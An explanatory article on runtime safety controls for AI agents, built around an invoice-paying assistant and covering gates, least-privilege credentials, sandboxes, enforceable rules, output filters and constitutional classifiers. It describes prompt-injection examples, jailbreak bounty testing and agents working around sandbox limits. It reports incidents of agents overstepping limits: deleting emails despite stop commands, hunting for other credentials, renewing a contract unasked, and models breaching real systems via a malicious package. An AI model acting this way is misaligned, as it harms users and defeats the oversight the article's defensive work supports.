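# Runtime Safety Measures for AI Systems That Can Act: Filters, Human Review, Monitoring, Staged Release and Incident Response

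## When a model can act: how one action happens and where it can be stopped

Runtime safety measures are controls that an organisation applies to an AI system while it is in use. They include limits on what the system can reach, filters on what it reads and writes, approval of individual actions, monitoring, release in stages, and procedures for stopping the system and repairing damage after a failure. A runtime control works on a particular action that the model is about to take or has just taken. By contrast, training changes what the model tends to do, and testing before release samples what it does in situations the testers thought of.

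These controls matter most where a model can do more than write. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 widely used products, points out that a chatbot often causes harm through a person who acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code that it wrote. A model connected to tools can cause the harm directly. Such a system is usually called an *agent*, meaning a model that works towards a goal by choosing and using tools over many steps. Its *actuation surface* is the set of tools, accounts and devices through which its output changes something outside the model.

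An imaginary company has an assistant that reads and sends mail and pays invoices. The assistant takes 100,000 actions a day, counting every message it opens and every record it looks up. One action in 10,000, or ten a day, is out of bounds, meaning that the company would have refused it if asked. These are round numbers, but they are enough to show how the controls behave at scale.

### From invoice to payment

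Suppose a supplier's invoice for €4,200 arrives by email. The *harness*, the software around the model, assembles a context: the company's standing instructions, the task, the supplier's message with its attachment, the results of earlier steps, and a list of the available tools with the required format for each one's arguments. The model reads this and produces a *tool call*, a structured request that names the payment tool and fills in the supplier's account, the amount and the invoice number.

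No money has moved yet, because the model never executes anything itself, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains to developers who build on Claude models. The harness takes the name and arguments from the model's reply and calls the payment system, using credentials that the company has issued, and then the money moves. The payment system's response goes back into the context, a log records the step, and the model either proposes another call or finishes. The sequence of steps in one task is called a *trajectory*. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports trajectories that range from a handful of steps to thousands, and the same agent may take a different route through the same task on another day.

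A *gate* is a check that allows, blocks or escalates a proposed action before the harness carries it out. Whether a company can add one depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and some code execution on its own servers, and these calls have usually finished by the time the company's software receives the reply. The company can leave these tools off, but it cannot easily put its own check in front of each call.

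The context is a weak point because it holds the company's instructions alongside text from sources such as a stranger's PDF, and either can influence what the model does next. Instructions can also be lost from the context. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, had connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue reported that the agent lost this instruction when its context was compacted (shortened to make room), and that it then tried to delete emails despite her repeated commands to stop. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Her approval rule existed only in the context. If the harness had enforced it by refusing any deletion she had not confirmed,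 compaction would not have removed it.

Controls can sit at several points along the path:

| Point on the path | What happens in the example | Controls that fit there |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | The company chooses mailboxes, accounts and tools | Limits on access |
| Context | The message and its attachment reach the model | Filters on requests and retrieved content |
| Proposed call | The model names a payee and an amount, or drafts a mail | Filters on outgoing text; approval by a rule, a classifier or a person |
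| Execution | The payment system receives the order | Limits inside the payment system, such as a ceiling per payee |
| Effect and record | Money has moved and the log has an entry | Monitoring; stopping the agent, revoking its credentials, recovering the money |

Staged release is missing from the table because it governs how many such paths run at once, and with which tools.

Only some of these controls can stop an action. Kaptein and colleagues argue that an instruction in the prompt makes a bad action less likely but does not stop it if the model proposes it anyway. Access control does block actions the assistant has no permission to take, such as sending mail. But ordinary access control does not take earlier steps into account. The company's assistant may need to read the supplier database, and it certainly needs to write to people outside, so it has both permissions. Those are all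 it needs to read the database and then mail its contents to a competitor. Each step is acceptable when checked alone, and the breach comes from doing them in that order. A gate can catch this only if it receives enough of the trajectory along with the proposed call.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security staff, advises putting each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A payment limit belongs in the payment system, where it applies no matter how the model came to propose the payment. The guide also says the log should record at least who started the task, which agent ran it, the relevant context and policy, the tool and the destination, any approvals and blocks, and the actual result. With less than that, an investigator may be unable to tell a blocked attempt from a completed transfer.

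Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of the 30 products they reviewed, and documented sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment) for 9. For another 9, they found no documented guardrails. They relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, so some of these products may have controls that their developers do not describe.

The stakes of a single tool call vary widely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, nearly half of the classified calls came from software engineering, and the paper's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. An assistant that mainly sends email and pays bills would presumably make a much higher share of irreversible calls.

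### Why an agent does what it should not

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated gate for the company's coding agent and sorts dangerous actions into four groups by cause.

An *overeager action* is a step that the agent takes in good faith towards the user's goal but that goes beyond what the user authorised. One agent in Anthropic's incident log met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. In an example from OpenAI that fits the invoice assistant exactly, the agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and pays to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. Even if the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, renewal means signing a contract, which nobody gave the agent authority to do. Such actions are hard to catch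 because they come from ordinary problem-solving carried too far, not from hostile reasoning.

Honest mistakes happen when the agent is wrong about what an action will affect. In Anthropic's examples, the agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, or wrongly treats a code branch as its own. The mail assistant could make a similar mistake by sending a reply about one supplier's prices to an address that it mistakes for the finance team's but that reaches every supplier.

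*Prompt injection* means planting instructions in content the agent reads, to redirect it from its user's task. CyberScoop described an OpenAI demonstration in which an attacker's email orders the agent to resign on the user's behalf. Some time afterwards the user wants an out-of-office reply, and the agent, which finds the planted email during that job, sends the boss a letter of resignation instead. The obvious attack on the company's assistant is a line in an invoice that gives "updated" bank details. Training a model to recognise such text helps, but Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* warns that an attacker can still exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

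The last cause on the engineers' list is a misaligned model, which in the standard case pursues a goal of its own. When the engineers described the gate, they wrote that they were not seeing this in practice. The company's position has since shifted. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

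Anthropic judged this conduct misaligned because the models reasoned with bias, explaining away evidence that the targets were real, and acted recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to evade oversight. Misaligned behaviour therefore now includes conduct that looks more like dangerous overeagerness than a secret plan. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

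Besides these four, there is deliberate misuse by the user. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven areas of harm include scams and fraud. At the invoice company, an employee might tell the assistant to pay a firm that the employee secretly owns.

The engineers argue that the cause hardly matters for a gate, since the remedy in all four of their cases is to block the action. This is less true for misuse. A gate that checks whether the user wanted the payment will let the employee's fraud through, because the employee did want it, so the gate has to check the payment against the company's rules instead. The cause matters even more for other controls. A filter that searches incoming mail for planted instructions can't stop the subscription renewal, because that case involves no hostile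 text.

### Ten bad actions among 100,000

Two numbers describe how well a gate or filter separates dangerous cases from harmless ones. The *miss rate*, also called the false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous cases it lets through. The *false-alarm rate*, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases it blocks or flags.

Put a gate with a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% in front of the company's assistant. Both figures come from Anthropic's tests of its coding gate, and a gate for mail and invoices would have figures of its own. On an average day the result is:

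| | Gate blocks | Gate allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 actions out of bounds | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 99,990 harmless actions | about 400 | about 99,590 |

The gate stops about 8 of the 10 bad actions. It also blocks about 400 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its blocks are correct. Most blocks are wrong despite the 0.4% false-alarm rate because that rate is the share of harmless actions blocked, and harmless actions outnumber bad ones ten thousand to one.

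The general formula for the share of correct blocks, or *precision*, uses the frequency of bad actions *p*, the miss rate *m* and the false-alarm rate *f*:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)f} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.83}{0.0001 \times 0.83 + 0.9999 \times 0.004} \approx 0.02$$

A block is still strong evidence that an action is bad, raising the odds about 200-fold, because the gate blocks 83% of bad actions and only 0.4% of harmless ones. But bad actions are so rare that a blocked action has only about a 1 in 50 chance of being bad.

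Catching more of the bad actions barely raises precision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 89% of dangerous commands were caught in a later test with different material. That catch rate would raise precision in the example from 2.0% to 2.2%. A gate that never missed would reach only 2.4% at the same false-alarm rate. For half of the blocks to be correct at the original miss rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 250 harmless actions to about 1 in 12,000.

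The same arithmetic undermines many published test results. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' tool calls. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, far more than any company should expect in normal operation. The paper also tested its own detectors at lower attack rates. One scored a respectable 0.879 on a standard measure, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. On a test set split evenly between attacks and harmless sessions, the formula implies that about 80% of this detector's alerts would be correct. With 2% of sessions under attack, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The assistant's rate of bad actions is 200 times lower than that 2%.

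At a precision of 2%, the burden of false alarms depends on what happens after a block. In Anthropic's coding agent, the refusal goes back to the model, which usually finds another way, so a false alarm adds one retry. If every block goes to an employee instead, that person has about 408 cases to review each day, of which 8 are real, and will soon learn that nearly every action should be approved.

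The 1.7 misses a day add up to about 620 a year. Some will be badly worded emails, and some may be large payments to strangers. The agent's *blast radius*, the harm it could still do with all enforced controls in place, determines how bad the worst miss can be. The company sets much of the blast radius before the assistant starts handling invoices.

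## Limiting what the agent can reach and change

Before the invoice company lets its assistant open any messages, it decides which systems the assistant can use and limits the damage the assistant could do through them. These limits work whether a bad action comes from a mistake, a planted instruction or a model with aims of its own, because they don't depend on anyone recognising the action as bad.

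### Finding the worst thing the agent can complete

The company deploying the agent first lists what the agent can read, what it can change and whom it can contact. OpenAI's enterprise guide calls this the agent's reachable surface. The company then uses the list to work out the *maximum completed effect*, the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before a decision has to come from outside the agent, for instance from an employee or a rule in the payment system.

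The guide's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If an employee must approve each reply, the agent can no longer send one alone, but it can still read sensitive records without approval. Those records are in its context before anyone sees the draft, and they could leak through another permitted action, such as a web search that contains a customer's details. OpenAI therefore advises limiting data access as well as outbound actions.

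For the invoice assistant, the inventory might look like this, with invented limits:

| System | Worst completed effect without limits | Limit | Worst completed effect with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | The whole balance goes to a stranger | Approved payees only; at most €10,000 per payee and €50,000 in total per day | €50,000 a day goes to suppliers who are not owed it |
| Outgoing mail | Contracts go to a competitor | Mail to a new address waits as a draft | Contracts go to an existing correspondent |
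| Mailboxes | Every mailbox is empty | One invoice mailbox; deleted mail stays recoverable for 30 days | Invoices disappear from view until someone restores them |
| Supplier database | Every supplier's bank details are wrong | Read access only | Details end up in a mail to an existing correspondent |

The rows depend on each other. Restricting payments to approved payees achieves little if the assistant can also edit the supplier database, because it could replace an approved supplier's account number with an attacker's. The total loss under a daily cap depends on how long it takes someone to notice. If the cap is €50,000 and the company reconciles its accounts once a week, it could lose €250,000 over five working days.

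Government advice is stricter than the table. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the centre wrote with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies in the United States, Canada and New Zealand, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests asking whether a process needs an agent, or whether the process itself could be dropped. The NCSC's summary, which New Business reprinted, adds that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. By these standards, an assistant that pays invoices unaided is a doubtful case. A cautious company would have it prepare payments and have a person release them.

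### Access for one task at a time

*Least privilege* means giving a user or a program only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task lasts. The guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners gives the example of a procurement agent set up without this limit. To avoid friction, an organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Security engineers call such an agent a *confused deputy*, meaning a trusted program that misuses its authority for someone who lacks it.

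OpenAI's remedy is to tie credentials to tasks. For example, when an invoice arrives, the company's software creates a task and a token that records who started the task, which agent is running it and what it is for. The harness exchanges the token for a narrower credential that works only at the payment system, for this payment and for a short time. A separate service keeps the underlying keys outside the model's context, so the model cannot leak them.

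This arrangement would stop the unauthorised subscription renewal described earlier. A general payment credential would let the renewal through, but if the credential covers only one invoice, the payment system rejects the renewal and the agent has to ask for new authority. According to OpenAI, an employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask, and conventional software would stop because renewals fall outside its rules, but an agent may reason that the renewal helps with its task. The narrow credential stops the agent where conventional software would have stopped.

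Permissions also become outdated. The government guidance recommends checking them on every request rather than only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an old permission long after the reason for it has gone. A connector that only reads data today may also gain a write function in its next update, and OpenAI advises keeping new functions disabled until their owner has reviewed them.

A short-lived credential with broad powers can still allow extensive damage, because software can do a great deal in ten minutes. Narrowing what the credential permits matters at least as much as shortening its life.

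### A sandbox with the network closed

Credentials control access only to systems that require them. An agent that can run commands can also read local files, start programs and open network connections, and limiting these actions requires a boundary around the machine itself. The harness does not automatically provide that boundary. OpenAI points out that a harness may run commands directly on an employee's computer, and that isolation depends on the environment in which the harness runs.

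The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents of unsanctioned behaviour by AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency recommends running higher-risk agents in robust sandboxes that block network connections by default and allow only listed destinations. The agency also counts API keys, login sessions and similar credentials as part of the blast radius.

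*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox built to test coding agents. All outbound traffic passes through a proxy that the agent cannot reconfigure and that allows connections to only about 205 domains. System directories are read-only, and the agent can write only to a small workspace, its caches and a few temporary folders. The agent runs as an ordinary user with no way to gain administrator rights, and any program it starts inherits the same restrictions. Before each run, automatic probes attempt the forbidden operations, including workarounds such as connecting to an IP address instead of a domain name. If a required probe gives the wrong result, the run does not start.

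This sandbox prevents tampering better than it protects secrets, because the agent can still read files almost everywhere. It could read a password left on the machine and send it out through any permitted website that accepts uploads.

### Caps, drafts and recoverable deletion

Some limits restrict how much an agent can do. The invoice company could cap spending per day, emails per hour and running time per task. An assistant stuck in a loop would then send 60 copies of a reminder before it stops, instead of 6,000. These caps don't check whether each email is right.

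Making a step reversible also reduces the largest effect the agent can complete. The assistant still does nearly all of the work when it drafts a message instead of sending it, moves mail to a recoverable folder instead of erasing it, or schedules a payment for the evening instead of making it at once. The same is true in OpenAI's coding example, where the agent may open a draft pull request (a proposed change that others can inspect) but may not merge the change or put it into production.

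The protection fails if the agent can complete the irreversible step itself. Keeping deleted files in a recoverable folder doesn't help if the agent can also empty that folder, and delaying payments helps only if someone checks the queue before the payments go out. Some actions have no reversible version, such as revealing a trade secret to a competitor. Logs need extra protection because recovery depends on them. In one scenario from the government guidance, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

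### Which rules a gate can enforce

Limits like "at most €10,000 per payee per day" are fixed rules that software checks before each action. In 2000 Fred Schneider showed that a monitor which watches a program and blocks its forbidden steps can enforce only *safety properties*. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite step and nothing afterward can undo it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to agents, with an email and payments assistant as the example.

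In symbols, let *P* be the set of action sequences that a rule accepts. The rule is a safety property if, for every sequence *x* outside *P*,

$$\exists n \; \forall y : \; x_{\le n}\, y \notin P$$

where $x_{\le n}$ is the first *n* actions of *x* and *y* is any continuation. Somewhere in every bad sequence there is a point *n* from which no continuation leads back to an acceptable one.

Ray asks for a gate that blocks every violation and never interferes with a sequence that obeys the rule. Such a gate exists exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory can track which beginnings are still acceptable. When both conditions hold, the gate follows the sequence and blocks any action that would make it unacceptable. If the rule is not a safety property, some sequence violates it even though, after every step, the sequence could still continue in a way that obeys the rule.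 The gate has to allow each of those steps, so it allows the whole violation.

Four rules for the invoice assistant show where the line runs.

*No payee receives more than €10,000 in a day.* The gate keeps a running total for each payee and day, and allows a payment of *v* only if

$$\text{spent}_{\text{payee, day}} + v \le 10{,}000$$

Two invoices of €4,200 total €8,400. A third would raise the total to €12,600, so the gate blocks that invoice. The check is exact as long as the date comes from a clock the agent cannot alter.

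Another rule is that *the assistant sends nothing after the company revokes its access*. To enforce it, the gate needs to store only whether the company has revoked access, and this check is also exact.

The rule *no personal data goes to anyone outside an approved list* has the form of a safety property, since a violation happens at the moment of sending. Checking the recipient against the list is easy, but deciding whether a text contains personal data requires a judge that will sometimes be wrong, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. Ray shows that for a single decision there is a best possible trade-off between misses and false blocks, which no combination of classifiers reading the same information can beat. The company can make the rule exact by tightening it, for example by refusing all attachments to unlisted addresses, but this would block many harmless ones.

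No gate can enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed by the supplier" by blocking payments. An unconfirmed payment may still be confirmed later, so the rule never fails at a definite step. Blocking payments in advance would also stop those that suppliers were going to confirm.

The company can often replace an unenforceable rule with a similar one that a monitor can enforce. For example, "no new payment to a supplier whose last payment has gone unconfirmed for a week" is a safety property. "No order leaves the queue before the supplier has confirmed the details" is also a safety property if the payment system can hold orders in a queue. Ray notes that a monitor can enforce more rules by holding actions back and releasing them later than by blocking them. Delaying a payment also gives the company time to cancel it.

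### LeanGuard: a rule gate under test

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a gate of this type in *LEANGUARD* and measured its drawbacks. The rules are written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. When the model proposes a tool call, the gate looks up the relevant facts in the company's records and the history of earlier calls. It allows the call only if a rule permits that kind of action, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no data is missing. Requirements can depend on earlier calls. For instance, the agent may have to look up an order before changing it.

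The gate does not accept text that the agent reads as evidence. If a planted note says that the customer agreed to an exchange, the gate still requires confirmation from a trusted screen, and that confirmation is valid once, for exactly that exchange. The researchers proved that the gate's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules for every possible history. A computer checks these proofs when the policy is built, so they don't delay any calls.

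They tested the gate on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. Each domain comes with a policy in ordinary language, and the team turned the parts that a tool check could enforce into 45 rules. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, then worked through 278 tasks in three conditions:

| | No gate | Gate that only refuses | Gate that explains the refusal |
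|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that went through and changed something | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the gate runs only the calls it has allowed. The 33 occurred in 28 of the 1,390 runs without a gate, or about 2%, and are a minimum because the researchers could not check customers' consent after the fact. The gate's effect on task success is more informative. When the gate only refused a call, success fell by 3.8 points overall. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, success fell by 1.8 points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance in this test. The hints helped agents complete the missing step, such as asking the customer, and then repeat the call successfully. Even with explanations, success fell by 7.9 points in retail, while it rose slightly in the other two domains.

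The proof covers only the step from rules to decisions. People wrote the rules with help from a language model, and the proofs would not detect a mistake in translating the original policy into rules. In the experiment, another model stood in for the trusted confirmation screen and sometimes produced wrong confirmations. The guarantee holds only if every consequential action passes through the gate.

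### Actions that never reach the gate

That last assumption often fails. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can turn into an effect, and only some of them are ordinary tool calls. An agent can also start a program that opens its own network connection, leave a process running after its task has ended, or hand a job to the computer's scheduler. The paper compares having no control with placing one at each of seven points, ranging from a gateway between the harness and its tools to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

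The researchers replayed 15 fixed actions with no model involved, while a sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. With both a gateway and the harness's own permission checks in place, the controls examined all seven tool calls. The other eight actions took effect unexamined, including writing files, starting programs, making direct network connections and reading credentials.

A control in the kernel could in principle monitor almost every path. ActPlane, the kernel product tested, examined seven of the 15 actions and missed the other eight, including all the tool calls, because it had no hooks at those points. Kernel controls also have less context. They can record that a program opened a file, but not which task or tool call the action belonged to. Adding more controls above the kernel doesn't close the gap, because five of the 15 paths bypass all of them, according to the paper's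 analysis. The 15 test actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so most of the full comparison rests on analysis of the designs. An action counted as examined if it reached a control, even though the control may still have made the wrong decision.

A payment rule in the invoice company's harness protects the company only if the assistant has no other way to reach the bank. If the assistant can run scripts and finds a bank credential in a configuration file, it can bypass the payment tool. Two measures already in the setup guard against this: the payment system's ceiling, which applies however the order is sent, and the sandbox's closed network. When Toyoda and colleagues blocked outbound traffic by default, the two direct network connections in their test failed, even though no rule had examined them.

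### Rules in a prompt and rules in software

Many teams write their limits in an instruction file that the agent reads before starting work. The simplest version of the daily cap is a sentence in that file. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) compared such a file with a software gate, after publishing the hypotheses and analysis code in advance. Three coding agents worked on small projects that each contained a temptation, such as a forbidden alternative to a route that had refused them, a destructive shortcut, or a planted instruction. The gate, a filter with no model in it, blocked and logged forbidden requests. The agents' usual permission prompts were off.

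In 90 steps with the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary five times, three times without the rules file and twice with it. All five attempts came from one agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, and the gate blocked every one. With no gate and a neutral file of the same length, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs.

These numbers are too small to show whether the rules file reduced attempts. Because of a scripting error, agents with the file always ran behind the gate at three of the four boundaries, so the study cannot show how often they would have crossed those boundaries without the gate. It does show that an agent can know the rules and still try to cross a boundary, and that the gate's result did not depend on whether the agent tried.

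The file also lowered one agent's score in separate coding tasks, where two of its rules conflicted. One required a safeguard against duplicate requests, and the other required doing exactly what the task specified. OpenAI's Codex CLI followed the first rule, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents followed the second, and their scores barely changed.

Limits that must hold every time should be enforced in software. Written instructions remain useful for matters that no exact rule captures, such as what tone a reminder should take or whether a supplier's request seems odd. They can also keep the agent from attempting actions that the gate would refuse.

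### Machines that move

Unlike mail and payments, a moving vehicle or robot needs a controller that actively makes it safe, because it keeps moving when its next command is blocked. This violates the assumption in Ray's theory that blocking an action has no external effect, so that doing nothing is always safe.

Imagine a cart in the invoice company's warehouse. An AI model plans its route and speed, while a small separate controller reads a distance scanner and can apply the brakes whatever the model wants. It brakes whenever a person is closer than

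$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + u\left(t + \frac{v}{a}\right)$$

where *v* is the cart's speed, *t* the controller's reaction time, *a* the deceleration under braking, and *u* the speed at which the person walks towards the cart. The first two terms are the distance the cart covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the person covers meanwhile. At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, braking at 2 metres per second squared and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, *d* is about 3.3 metres.

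Engineers can verify this simple controller thoroughly because they need to understand only the scanner, the brakes and one formula, not the model. An exclusion zone works the same way, except that the controller brakes early enough to stop the machine before it reaches a line on a map rather than a person. Researchers call such an overriding layer a *shield*. Unlike a payment gate, a shield can replace a dangerous command with a safe one, as Sankar and colleagues note.

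The guarantee depends on the assumed braking power and on what the scanner can detect. If a wet floor halves the braking power, the cart needs 5.9 metres to stop, and a controller set for 3.3 metres brakes too late. The controller cannot protect a person the scanner does not detect. Stopping is also not always safe. A cart can stop anywhere, but a drone has to land and a car on a motorway has to leave the lane. Both manoeuvres require the backup controller to perceive much more of its surroundings, which makes the controller harder to verify.

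### What restriction costs and what it leaves open

Tight limits reduce what an agent can achieve. Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then in their sandbox. Every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%. Seven of the tasks were impossible in the sandbox because they required something it forbids.

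The agents rarely gave up when they met a barrier. On the tasks that were still possible, most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time, and most of the rest ended in wrong solutions. In 100 runs on each of two tasks, nearly all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source code because the agent could not install it. This persistence was harmless in the experiment, but the same habit leads an agent that meets a login error to search for other credentials. A company that tightens access should therefore expect its agent to try to get around the new limits.

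Much of the drop in success is predictable. Each benchmark task comes with a known solution, and the researchers checked whether it still worked inside the sandbox. Success fell by 2 points on tasks where it did, which is within the noise, and by 15.8 points on tasks where it didn't but another solution existed. Before a company switches on new limits, it can run a similar check by replaying a few weeks of ordinary invoices under them.

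Severely restricting an agent's access can make it much safer but nearly useless. In a second test, on simulated applications under attack, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read but not to change anything. The success rate of attacks through malicious requests fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where legitimate tasks rarely required a change, success on those tasks stayed at about 75%. The attacks that still succeeded did harm through what the agent told the user, such as a wrong amount on a bill, which required no forbidden action. According to OpenAI's guide, excessive friction also leads employees to move to tools that nobody controls.

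Sandboxes also fail because people configure them wrongly, as happened in the 2026 evaluation incidents in which the environment was the only barrier. Even in Dhuri's experiment, which was meant to test boundaries, every agent could read the API keys for four AI providers. One run printed all four keys, though no agent used another provider's key. The NCSC's interim advice warns that agents may find such weaknesses themselves and use them to escape.

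Finally, permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result even when no single agent takes all of them. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank with one agent on the advisory side, another on the trading side, and a rule that confidential deal information must not pass between them. The advisory agent reads the deal file and then delegates a question to the trading agent. Each agent stays within its permissions, so a gate that checks only one of them finds nothing wrong. Catching this requires monitoring the whole sequence of steps across both agents.

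A gate that records earlier actions can handle simpler combinations. It can enforce a safety property such as "no mail to outsiders after reading the supplier database" by recording only whether the read has happened. But the invoice assistant looks up suppliers in order to write to them, so this rule would stop most of its work. The company has to allow some mail after a read, and safety then depends on what the mail contains. Safety also depends on the content of incoming messages, because the assistant's job is to read invoices from strangers and no access limit can keep their text away from it.

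## Filtering requests, retrieved content and outputs

Where access limits cannot help, the company has to examine the text itself. A *filter* is a classifier, usually a language model, that screens text for prohibited or hostile material. The invoice company can use filters in three places. The first screens users' requests, such as an employee's request for a fake notice from a supplier's bank. The second screens what the assistant reads, including every PDF that a stranger sends. The third screens what the model writes, including answers to employees and the text of outgoing emails.

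Requests, retrieved content and outputs each need their own filter because the same words can mean different things in each. "Please pay the balance into the account below" is routine as a request from the finance manager, suspicious in an invoice from an unknown address, and probably correct in a reminder the company sends to a customer.

The company would not build most of these filters. The model's developer runs the filters that guard against serious misuse, such as cyberattacks and weapons development, on its own servers. The company can add filters for matters only it knows about, such as which contracts are confidential.

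### From a written policy to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built filters against *universal jailbreaks*, which are ways of prompting that get a model past its safeguards on nearly every question in a field. The method starts with a written policy, called a constitution, that lists what the filter should stop and what it should let through. The chemical-weapons policy, for example, forbids purifying restricted chemicals but allows explaining high-school chemistry. The list of allowed topics is essential for limiting refusals of harmless questions.

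A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes requests across all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Software creates more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and combining them with known jailbreak techniques, and a model generates further attacks. The team adds a large pool of harmless requests and answers from contractors. It then trains two language models on the labelled examples, one to judge requests and the other to judge answers.

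Because the examples are synthetic, the developer can create training data without waiting for real misuse. When a new threat appears, the developer edits the policy, generates new examples and trains again, but an error in the policy carries over into thousands of examples.

### Stopping an answer partway through

Chat products display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter that waited for the end would act too late. The output classifier in the 2025 system therefore estimates, after every token (a word or a piece of one), how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as this estimate passes a threshold, but it cannot take back text that the user has already read. During testing, one attack looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged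 the answer.

Tool calls are easier to screen in this respect. The harness cannot pay an invoice until the model has finished specifying the payee and the amount, so a filter can check the whole call before it runs.

Training such a classifier is awkward because the labels apply to whole answers. Two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one may go on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would then push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor to the 2025 work, solve this by weighting the tokens. If $\bar z_t$ is the classifier's raw score at token *t*, averaged over the last 16 tokens, training minimises

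$$\sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

where *y* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, *σ* turns a score into a probability, *ℓ* is the usual penalty for a wrong probability, and *τ* sets how strongly high scores dominate. With *τ* = 1, as in the paper, a token with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as a token with a score of −4. A low score on a harmless opening therefore costs almost nothing, even if the answer later turns harmful. A confident alarm in a harmless answer costs a great deal, which is appropriate because one alarm ends the answer. The averaging keeps a single odd word from triggering it.

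### The 2025 system and its successor

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of their system in different ways. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get the stricter version to answer ten forbidden questions, with up to $15,000 on offer. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, this prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to use.

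The team then built a more practical version and tested it on automatically generated attacks, whose success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. The most persuasive evidence of robustness therefore comes from a different system than the one with acceptable refusal rates and compute use. Anthropic later reported that participants in another bounty programme did find one universal jailbreak.

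For the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks on requests and answers with a classifier that reads both together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. This change alone halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run than the older design.

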